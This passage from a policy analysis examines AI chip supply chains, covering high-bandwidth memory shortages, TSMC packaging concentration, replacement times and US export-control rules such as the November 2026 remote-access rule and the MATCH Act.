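A fall in accelerator production usually causes a smaller fall in training, at least at first, because installed chips keep working. Suppose data centres have 20 million accelerators and expect 8 million more over the year. If production stops for six months, they end the year with 24 million instead of 28 million. The stoppage halves the year's output but leaves the stock only 14 per cent smaller. If each new chip is twice as fast as an old one, the loss of compute is 22 per cent. The longer the interruption lasts, the closer the loss of compute comes to the loss of output.

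Accelerators already in production also delay the effect of a supply cutoff. If the supply of processors stopped today, TSMC could keep packaging those it had already made, so shipments would continue for roughly 16 weeks. A halt in HBM deliveries would reduce shipments after about eight weeks, or later if designers held stocks. Two inputs with the same score in the formula can therefore give a government very different amounts of time to respond.

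Developers can also move chips from serving users to training new models. In the simple case above, without faster new chips, suppose they had planned to use 40 per cent of their 28 million accelerators for training. They could keep all 11.2 million of those running and absorb the whole loss by cutting the number of chips that serve users by 24 per cent. A test that counted only training compute would then show no harm.

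Such shifts have limits. A company that cuts its service loses the revenue that pays for the next model, and chips scattered among many small data centres are hard to combine for one large training run. Scattered chips are better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results, because producing attempts is much the same work as serving users. Since chips can move between serving users and training, an office would do better to record the total compute lost first and then estimate how much of that loss would fall on training.

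Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about four hundredths of a cent a question, a 750-fold fall and far steeper than the average. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average fall at about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

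The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running finished models. Some cheap models learn from the outputs of larger ones, so their low running cost partly depends on earlier, expensive training. If training costs fell as fast as running costs, a developer with 10 per cent less compute would reach a given score about two weeks later, and one with half the compute about three months later. If the compute needed for training fell only threefold a year, the delays would be about five weeks and seven and a half months.

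These delays are for reaching a fixed score, but the frontier keeps moving, because a developer with plenty of chips can use the same better algorithms to get further ahead. Falling costs are therefore reassuring if a government wants its hospitals or ministries to have a model as good as today's best, but much less so if it wants its developers to stay in front, which is the usual reason for using this criterion.

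### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the best current example of an item that limits frontier training, and it is also the most expensive part of an accelerator. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. HBM accounts for $2,900 of that, packaging for $1,100, and the processor for less than 15 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs across all the AI chips of the four designers rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. If the errors in the cost estimates all pushed that share in the same direction, the late-2025 figure could be as low as 54 per cent or as high as 73 per cent.

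As with minerals, a high cost does not make an item critical, and the formula contains no prices. But the rising share does reflect the amount of memory in each chip, which the formula includes. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Enough HBM for 8 million H200s would equip only about 4 million B300s, so manufacturers can expand production steadily and still not meet demand.

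SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the HBM in leading accelerators. If one of them supplied a third of the world's HBM and stopped production while the other two were sold out, accelerator production would fall by about a third once stocks ran down. The actual loss would depend on which customers that supplier served, because memory makers and accelerator designers have to test each new type of stack together.

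In December 2024 the US restricted sales of HBM to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) gave companies until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month. That would be enough for more than a million accelerators with six stacks each, the number in an H200, although older stacks hold less memory. This stockpile postponed the shortage, so estimates of the control's effect on Chinese training have to account for it.

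The control then largely closed the Chinese market to the three manufacturers. The four US designers were increasing their orders at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all the world's HBM. Denying a rival an item has an extra benefit when the item is the binding constraint, because some of the capacity that had served the rival can supply domestic buyers. If the item were plentiful, the same control would hurt the rival without increasing the number of accelerators at home.

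The shortage continued throughout 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027 and mentioned reports that customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. By late October, SK Hynix was forecasting a shortage of memory in general until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

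SK Hynix managers told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much as the company could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of its earnings call. Counting orders still under negotiation, the managers said its memory capacity was effectively sold out until 2029. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028. Samsung says this is because new factories take time to build and the next generations of HBM need larger chips and more wiring steps.

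Memory makers benefit when customers believe a shortage will last, since that belief supports high prices and long contracts. Customers may also order more than they need, hoping to get enough. But SK Hynix's contracts, most of which run for five years, require deposits, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they expected a glut soon. The evidence for a shortage in 2027 is therefore strong. The forecast for 2030 is much more speculative because it depends on AI spending several years ahead.

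Some buyers have already asked for stacks of eight memory chips instead of 12, including Nvidia, according to Chinese press reports. With the shorter stacks, the same number of memory chips can supply 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory. SK Hynix's managers described this as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply, and they expect denser memory chips to make up much of the lost capacity.

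The proportions in the formula are therefore fixed within a design but can change in the next one. A shortage of a few months will reduce output by roughly the amount the formula gives, but over two or three years designers can use less of the scarce input in each accelerator. The extra accelerators will not raise training compute in proportion to their number, because a processor does less work when it has to wait for data.

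### Turning the criterion into numbers

Export officials have to assess a chip before they know what it will train, so they use technical thresholds as a proxy for its usefulness. The main one is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It works at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same, and a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting a different format.

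The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800. It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92. Without this measure, a designer could split a powerful processor into several smaller ones, each below the main threshold, since splitting lowers the TPP of each piece but does not change its density.

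Neither measure accounts for memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of about 2,400, half the main threshold, but its HBM could deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, close to the H200's 4,800. Such a chip is slow at training but good at serving users, because a language model has to read a large amount of data from memory for each word it produces.

The January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review of exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, while Nvidia's B200 is well over both limits. The rule describes the chips it covers as the H200 "and its equivalents", which suggests that officials based the limits on existing products rather than on what frontier training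 requires.

A limit on each chip restricts training only imperfectly, since a developer can use two slower chips instead of one fast one, at a higher cost for power and networking. The January rule therefore also limits quantity. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the combined TPP its maker has shipped to American users.

Exporters must also certify that their sales will not delay American orders or divert "global foundry capacity" from chips for American users. This is close to the fixed-proportions model, but foundries make logic chips, and in 2026 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. An exporter could truthfully certify that its sales will not divert foundry capacity and still use memory that an American customer's accelerator needs. The promise not to delay American orders might still prevent this if officials check memory supplies as well as wafers.

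### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled accelerator could legally rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

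Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one if the compute is for those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s.

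This is a low threshold for a rule about frontier training. A cluster of 760 H200s running at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of common estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The rule will therefore cover many projects far below the frontier, although BIS will consider applications case by case and may approve them.

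The rule's method of counting compute fits training better than its threshold does. The rule adds up the chips in one data centre, or in several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. It could use those chips to run models for customers, but it would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results.

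A licence requirement can also arise after the chips have arrived, if a data centre takes on Chinese customers. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. This part of the rule does not cover HBM sold on its own, which makes sense because data centres install finished accelerators. The December 2024 control on HBM still applies.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat". Large recommender systems can run on the same accelerators as language models, so the exemption depends on how the chips are used. That makes it harder to enforce than a threshold based on TPP, which a laboratory can measure. A customer can switch rented servers from recommending videos to training a model, and the exporter may never find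 out.

The same rule requires licences for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS regards these countries as likely smuggling routes. There is some evidence for this in Malaysia's case, as Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through the country to China.

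### Should frontier training come first?

One argument for ranking frontier training first is that the most capable models will shape military and economic power, and compute largely determines who can build them. On this view, an office should first examine the items that limit training compute.

A trained model has no effect on military or economic power until someone runs it. BIS's justification for the November rule refers to both training and running models, and the dangers it lists, such as cyber-espionage and help with weapons design, arise when people use them. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The distinction between training and use makes little difference for HBM or packaging, because the same accelerators train models and serve users. It matters more for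 chips like the H20, which would rank low on a test of training but high on a test of use.

The claim about compute has good support. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI models' general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. They also argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and few companies can make them. But an office that mistakes ease of control for importance will rank chips too high. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, makes compute look more important. They also note that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much compute and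 data as earlier researchers had.

A government that cares about its lead should also consider who else would lose compute. If an HBM shortage slowed American and Chinese developers equally, their order would stay the same. Stewart cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Some disruptions could therefore reduce American training but still widen the American lead, and a count of lost accelerator-years would not show this.

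Military needs are the clearest exception to the argument. A guided missile or a small drone can work with modest chips that are not used in frontier training. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls will not address specialised military AI that needs little compute. A defence ministry that ranked items by their importance to frontier training would put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) near the top and might leave out the chips used in its missiles.

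A disruption that hardly affects AI training can also do more economic harm than one that reduces the supply of accelerators. For example, the South African rhodium cut-off that the USGS team simulated would cost the United States $64.3 billion. In the example at the start of this section, losing a tenth of the HBM meant 800,000 fewer accelerators, worth about $26 billion if they were B200s. Epoch AI's figures for the B200 imply a price of about $32,000 each, based on a production cost of $6,400 and a gross margin of about 80 per cent.

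This comparison is rough, because a sale price is not the same as lost GDP and some buyers would have paid more. On these figures, the HBM loss would outrank the rhodium loss only if officials valued each missing accelerator at about $80,000, two and a half times its price. The value above the price would have to come from the security benefit of staying ahead in AI. A government may well believe the lead is worth that much, but it should state the figure openly, because no one can derive it from the supply data or the formula.

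## How hard an item is to replace: concentration, substitutes and time

A shortage of HBM or packaging does more harm the longer it lasts, so analysts also need to know how hard each item is to replace. An item can be hard to replace because few firms or countries supply it, because it has no substitute, or because new supply takes a long time to arrive. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two.

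China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, according to Akimitsu. But cobalt-free batteries made up more than 55 per cent of the electric-car market in 2025, so a carmaker facing a cobalt shortage could buy more of those. Nitrogen has no practical substitute in a chip factory, but it has many suppliers, and a tanker can bring more within days. Electricity has many producers and can come from gas, nuclear or solar plants, but generating capacity is slow to replace. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

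Extreme-ultraviolet lithography appears in almost every discussion of chip supply because its supply is concentrated, it is hard to substitute, and it takes a long time to replace. For most items, these three problems have to be checked separately. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat of natural disasters that struck suppliers, which found that customers were harmed mainly when the input was specific and hard to substitute.

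### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which also appears in the EU's formula for supply risk:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's market share in per cent. A single supplier gives an index of 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

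For advanced packaging, Akimitsu uses an estimate that TSMC has 90 per cent of the market. That share adds 90², or 8,100, points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The remaining 10 per cent would add only 100 points if one rival held all of it, and 10 points if ten rivals held 1 per cent each. Akimitsu leaves it out, so 8,100 is a lower bound. A score of 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 suppliers of equal size.

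Akimitsu's study puts many steps in the AI supply chain on this one scale. Its figures for cloud computing (Synergy Research Group), HBM (Counterpoint Research), and packaging and design software (TrendForce) come from market-research firms, and its rare-earth figure comes from the International Energy Agency. Lithography needs no estimate because ASML is the only supplier.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal suppliers | What the index counts |
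|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Firms |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 | Firms |
| HBM | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Firms |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Countries |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 | Firms |

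US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. They chose that threshold for judging mergers, where the main worry is higher prices, and it has no special meaning for the risk of losing supply.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steadily from AI models and cloud services back towards raw materials. This pattern depends partly on which items are compared. Copper mining, which is missing from the study's main table, is at the start of the chain but has a concentration score of 1,206, lower than that of cloud computing. An item's position in the chain is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its concentration.

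### Limits of the index

Packaging and rare-earth processing have the same score but carry different risks. A fire at one Chinese rare-earth plant would leave the others running, while an order from the Chinese government could stop exports from all of them. TSMC is a single company, so one business decision, strike or cyberattack could affect its entire 90 per cent share. Analysts should measure concentration by country if they are concerned about government action, and by firm or, better still, by factory if they are concerned about accidents.

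Counting suppliers by country instead of by firm can change a concentration score a great deal. An HHI of 4,174 for HBM fits three manufacturers with market shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent. Two of the three are South Korean, and counting them as one supplier raises the index to about 6,600. For developers of frontier AI models, Akimitsu's index is about 500 by firm but over 5,000 by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

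How the market is defined matters just as much. Akimitsu's packaging figure covers TSMC's CoWoS technology. Suppose TSMC supplies 90 of the 100 units in the CoWoS market, and rival methods supply another 50. If customers regard those methods as equivalent, TSMC's share falls to 60 per cent and the index to between 3,600 and 5,200, depending on how many rivals there are. Akimitsu argues that users have no substitute for any step in the study. That may be true, but the index does not measure this, so an analyst needs separate evidence about substitutes.

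A high index can also mean that one supplier is simply better than the rest. *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research, attributes the lead of TSMC's newest packaging to mature technology and high yields, meaning that few packages fail. This may reassure competition lawyers, but a government worried about earthquakes still depends on one supplier. The reason for the lead also affects how fast others could step in. A rival that only charges more can fill orders as soon as customers accept its price, while a rival with low yields first has to learn how to make the product reliably.

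Finally, the numbers are imprecise. Akimitsu labels several of the chip figures as analysts' estimates and warns that some change from quarter to quarter. The cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. A gap as wide as the one between 1,410 and 8,100 would remain even if the errors were large, but a difference of a few hundred points is too small to justify ranking one item above another.

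### Higher prices or lost supply

A dominant supplier can raise prices or stop selling. Akimitsu's argument that only lost supply is a serious threat for cheap inputs such as gallium rests on the input's share of the product's cost:

θ = p × x / C

Here p is the input's price, x is the amount of the input in each product and C is the cost of making the product. If the input's price rises by 10 per cent, the product's cost rises by θ times 10 per cent.

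Nvidia's B200 accelerator costs about $6,400 to make. If it contained $1 worth of some material, a tenfold rise in that material's price would add $9, or about 0.14 per cent, which Nvidia would hardly notice. HBM makes up 45 per cent of the B200's cost, so doubling its price would add about $2,900. Akimitsu's argument therefore works for minerals but much less well for memory, where a price rise would also do harm.

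The argument also makes partial shortages less alarming, because accelerator makers could outbid a material's other users, as they could for logic wafers. If accelerators use 5 per cent of the world's supply of a metal and half the supply disappears, accelerator production might continue as before. A shortage threatens AI hardware when almost all the supply disappears, or when a government forbids sales to particular buyers, whatever they offer to pay. An analyst should therefore find out what share of the material AI hardware uses, and whether the likely disruption is an accident or a ban.

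### Substitutes for TSMC's packaging

Packaging shows how to test a claim that an item has no substitutes. An older version of CoWoS places the processor and HBM on a continuous slice of silicon called an interposer, which can hold two processor chips and eight HBM stacks. Larger accelerators need CoWoS-L, which Nvidia and AMD already use. In CoWoS-L, small silicon bridges inside the interposer carry data between chips.

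The main alternative to CoWoS is Intel's EMIB. According to TrendForce News, EMIB puts silicon bridges in the substrate, the base under the chips, which avoids the cost of a full-size interposer. But the bridges have limited room for wiring, which reduces bandwidth and slightly increases delays, according to DRAMeXchange, which publishes TrendForce research. EMIB therefore appeals mainly to companies that design their own AI chips, and less to makers of graphics processors. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections that shorten the signal's path. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis considers it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators.

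TrendForce expects Google to start using EMIB-T in 2027, and Amazon's cloud division is testing EMIB, 蘇 reports. It also expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice until 2028. How hard packaging is to replace therefore depends on the customer. Google may soon have a workable substitute, while Nvidia would probably have to accept a slower product or wait. An office that cares about particular companies should score packaging separately for each, because a single score would not show this difference.

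Shortages have helped create the alternatives. CoWoS has been scarce since 2023, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, and customers have moved some orders to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor. TrendForce News' *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech* relays a report that Powertech, another Taiwanese packaging company, has won large orders with a method that rivals CoWoS-L. TSMC has signed a long-term agreement with Amkor to ease the shortage, according to CNA's *台積電攻CoPoS鞏固先進封裝霸主 英特爾緊追* (2026). TSMC's 90 per cent share in 2025 may therefore be out of date fairly soon.

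TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has welcomed the competition. He told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Epoch AI found that the packaging shortage eased in 2025, but demand has kept growing, and a company that has secured its memory may still be waiting for packaging.

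Wei welcomed Intel because more packaging elsewhere helps TSMC sell more wafers. An accelerator packaged by Intel can still contain a processor made by TSMC, so Intel's packaging would protect a customer against a fire in TSMC's packaging plants, but not against the loss of TSMC's chip factories. SPIL and Powertech would help even less in a blockade of Taiwan, because they are Taiwanese too.

### Estimating time to replace

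Time to replace is how long users would need to restore full output after losing a supplier. An analyst can estimate it from how long stocks would last, how soon customers could approve another supplier, and how long new capacity would take to build.

Stocks are easy to overestimate. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026, but customers could not keep building accelerators for 87 days if TSMC stopped work. The accounting figure normally includes unfinished wafers, and it rose by seven days that quarter mainly because the company was starting up its 2-nanometre production. Analysts can estimate how many months stocks would last by dividing the amount of finished, interchangeable stock outside the affected factories by the monthly shortfall.

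The next step is qualification, in which a customer checks that another supplier's product works in its own. Qualifying a solvent may take some months of test runs. For an advanced processor, engineers have to adapt the design to another factory's process, make test chips and correct the faults. TSMC's Wei said that moving to a new chipmaking partner takes about five years, though TSMC benefits if customers believe this. The figure also includes time to prepare the factory, so a customer whose design two chipmakers already make could switch much faster.

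If other suppliers have no spare capacity, replacing an item means building more. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Packaging capacity can grow faster, at least at an experienced company. TSMC, for example, expanded its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in two years. Adding all these times together would overestimate the delay because some steps can overlap. For instance, a customer can test samples from a pilot line while the supplier builds the main factory.

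The example below shows why time needs its own score. Suppose a speciality gas and a type of logic chip each have two equal suppliers, so both have an HHI of 5,000. Buyers use 100 units of each a month and hold 100 units of each in stock. One supplier of each then shuts down for good, and the remaining suppliers are already at full capacity.

For the gas, another chemical company passes testing after six months and fills the whole gap. For the chip, a new factory takes 30 months to build, then increases its output steadily over another 18 months. These figures are the midpoints of Wei's ranges. The table shows the total number of units users have gone without since their stocks ran out.

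| Time since the shutdown | Gas: units lost | Logic chip: units lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 200 | 200 |
| 12 months | 200 | 500 |
| 24 months | 200 | 1,100 |
| 48 months | 200 | 1,850 |

For six months the two shortages look identical. By the end, users have lost two months of normal supply of the gas and 18.5 months of the chip. The general formula is:

Months of supply lost = s × (W + R/2) − I

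The lost supplier's share, as a fraction, is s. W is the number of months before replacement supply arrives, R is the number of months it takes to build up to full output, and I is the stock in months of normal use. For the chip, the result is 0.5 × (30 + 9) − 1 = 18.5. A negative result means that stocks cover the whole gap.

The formula also shows where a stockpile is worth having. Doubling the stock would halve the loss of gas, from 200 units to 100, but would cut the loss of chips by only about 5 per cent. Covering the whole chip gap would take a stock equal to 19.5 months of normal supply. For items this slow to replace, paying to qualify a second supplier in advance is likely to help more, because it shortens W.

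All of these inputs are uncertain. W usually matters most, so an office should give it a range. If the wait for the chip were 18 months instead of 30, the loss would fall from 18.5 months of supply to 12.5. That is still about six times the loss for the gas, so an error of that size would not change the ranking of the two items. Growing demand would increase the loss, because a replacement factory that matches the old output may be too small by the time it opens. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent in 2026.

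### Suppliers that buyers cannot see

Every measure so far assumes that the analyst knows who the suppliers are, but buyers often know only the company that invoices them. *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025) examines this problem for reconfigurable chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). FPGAs account for only about $10 billion in worldwide sales a year, roughly 1.4 per cent of the chip market, but the Javelin anti-tank missile, the F-35 fighter, mobile networks and Microsoft's data centres all use them.

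FPGAs are hard to replace, even though the technology is modest. A general-purpose processor is more flexible than an FPGA but slower at a specialised task, and a custom chip is faster but costly to design for small orders. Higher prices are a lesser worry. The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, the online version of the study, estimates that Tesla could absorb about a fivefold rise in FPGA prices before losing its gross profit. The calculation assumes that each car contains $950 worth of FPGAs, which seems high because it starts from an industry average of about $1,000 for all the chips in a vehicle. With fewer FPGAs per car, Tesla could absorb an even larger rise.

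Kidd and colleagues divide the risk of losing supply into "can't make", as when an earthquake wrecks a factory, and "won't sell", as when a government forbids exports or a manufacturer prefers more profitable customers. They rate the probability of "can't make" as low and that of "won't sell" as moderate. The small size of the market adds to the "won't sell" risk, because a government that cut off American buyers would lose little revenue and could still disrupt weapons production. Kidd and colleagues do not quantify these ratings, which are judgements based partly on interviews with unnamed people in the industry.

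Measuring concentration only among direct suppliers can miss a dependence further up the chain. Suppose a missile maker can choose between three American brands of FPGA with market shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The HHI is 3,800, equivalent to 2.6 equal suppliers. But if all three brands use the same factory in Taiwan, the HHI for manufacturing is 10,000, and switching brands would not help if an earthquake stopped production there. Most manufacturing and packaging of FPGAs for American companies takes place abroad, according to the Atlantic Council study.

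Chip factories depend on suppliers of machines and materials. The study mentions ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and China's gallium, but both need a closer look before they count as FPGA dependencies. Most FPGAs are made on processes of between 16 and 28 nanometres, which do not need extreme-ultraviolet lithography. FPGAs are silicon chips, so an analyst would have to find out where gallium is used in their production, and how much. Simply listing suppliers can overstate an item's exposure when the names are worrying, or understate it when they are familiar brands.

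BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, based on the mandatory survey of companies, found that end users also knew little about the supply chains behind their chips. Of the chips that Chinese factories made for respondents, 31 per cent had no other factory available, according to the passage that the risk-research firm Kharon quotes. Some suppliers had looked for factories outside China and found none willing to take the work, partly because it did not pay well enough. The time needed to replace those chips depends on the price, so a government that guaranteed orders might find a willing factory much sooner.

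Older chips can be harder to replace than new ones. The Atlantic Council study advises against building new American factories for FPGAs, partly because manufacturers no longer make many of the older chipmaking machines. Few of these machines are idle, since about 90 per cent of the equipment ASML has ever sold is still in use. The study recommends a stockpile instead. Stockpiling suits FPGAs far better than accelerators because a single FPGA model often stays in production for five to 25 years and owners can reconfigure it for a new task. Engineers could also redesign some products to use the stockpiled models.

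To choose those models, officials need to know which ones share a factory. Kidd and colleagues want the Commerce Department's Supply Chain Center to collect data on individual product numbers, including quantities, prices, suppliers and the countries where key inputs originate. They would make providing this data a condition of federal subsidies and purchases. Each record has to identify the product, the factory that made the chip, the plant that packaged it and the remaining stock. A description such as "an FPGA from an American company" is too vague.

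Officials would then repeat the exercise for each supplier's suppliers, and match the records so that one factory does not appear under several names. This quickly becomes unmanageable, since four tiers would contain more than 11,000 links if every company had ten suppliers. An analyst can cut most of them by stopping at any input, such as nitrogen, that has many independent suppliers and takes little time to replace. The analyst should keep tracing inputs that several supposedly separate products share. One candidate is T-glass, a glass cloth that stiffens the substrates under large chips. I-Connect007 lists it among the materials in short supply. TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB packages both sit on such substrates, so a customer who moved from TSMC to Intel to escape one shortage could still face a shortage of T-glass.

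## What a rival cannot make: ranking for export controls

The United States would struggle to replace Chinese gallium, but it would gain nothing by withholding gallium from China. Export controls aim to deny a rival an item, so the case for them is stronger the longer the rival would need to replace it.

An item belongs on a control list only if its foreign availability is low, so that the rival has no good alternative source. The government must also be able to enforce the control, and the benefit must exceed the cost to its own industry. Section 1758 requires officials to weigh similar factors. A simple formula shows how they interact:

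Net benefit per year = B × (1 − f) × e − C

B is what the government would gain if the rival lost its whole supply, and f is the share of the rival's needs that other sources could meet. Enforcement, e, is the share of the remaining supply that the control stops. C is the cost at home, including lost sales and any retaliation.

Suppose B is $10 billion, f is 20 per cent, e is 90 per cent and C is $3 billion. The control is then worth $4.2 billion a year. If the rival learns to meet 70 per cent of its own needs, f rises to 70 per cent and the control loses $0.3 billion a year. Nobody can measure B precisely, but even a very valuable item can be a poor choice for a control if the rival can make most of what it needs.

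A rival can make an item itself or buy it from a third country. The second option matters a great deal for chipmaking equipment, because Dutch and Japanese companies also make much of it. If the United States blocks exports of an American tool to China and a Japanese company sells an equivalent there, the American company loses a customer with little effect on China.

### The MATCH Act's test

Members of Congress tried in 2026 to write a test of this kind into law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require officials to list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make for itself, block most sales of it to China, and press allies to do the same.

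Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. A week later, Representative Michael Baumgartner, also a Republican, offered a House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

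On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill. It includes the MATCH Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take it up on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was likely to adopt the controls within days. Negotiators may have changed the definition since June, but the earlier texts show that a few words in it can greatly change what the controls cover.

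Both House texts use the term "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment", which covers machines and their components. To qualify, an item must first be one "that is or can be made subject to" US export rules. This condition excludes almost nothing, because it covers every foreign machine with any controlled American content and every machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. It gives the US government a legal claim over an item but does not rank it.

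The head of BIS and the Secretary of State, coordinating with the Defense and Energy Departments, must then determine that "no country of concern" makes the item in high volume and with comparable capabilities. These countries are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any others the Secretary of State designates. In practice, the test is about China. Because the clause joins volume and capability with "and", Chinese production keeps an item off the list only if it meets both conditions. An excellent prototype or a large output of poor machines would not be enough.

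This covers what China makes but not what it can buy from others, which is the other half of foreign availability. The House texts deal with other sellers separately, by giving allied countries that make such equipment 240 days to adopt matching controls. If they do not, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to their exports. A tool that Japan sells freely to China can therefore be on the list, even though an American control on it would be pointless by a conventional assessment.

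The last part of the definition adds some items automatically. The three texts differ on this and on the comparison itself:

| | Senate bill, 13 April | House text, 20 April | House text, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The global market leader's product | The global market leader's product | The product sold by the US and allied suppliers |
| Volume | 75% of current demand from countries of concern | "High volume", undefined | "High volume", undefined |
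| Comparable | Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be indifferent or prefer it | Undefined | Undefined |
| Automatically included | All immersion lithography machines, some etching and deposition tools, and anything that already needs a licence | Equipment that the US or an ally already normally refuses, with its parts, plus certain control-list entries | Certain control-list entries |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |

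An item on the automatic list stays there even if China learns to make it just as well. The April House text has the widest wording on parts. Read broadly, it would include an ordinary valve because the valve goes into a machine the United States already refuses to sell. The June text drops that category.

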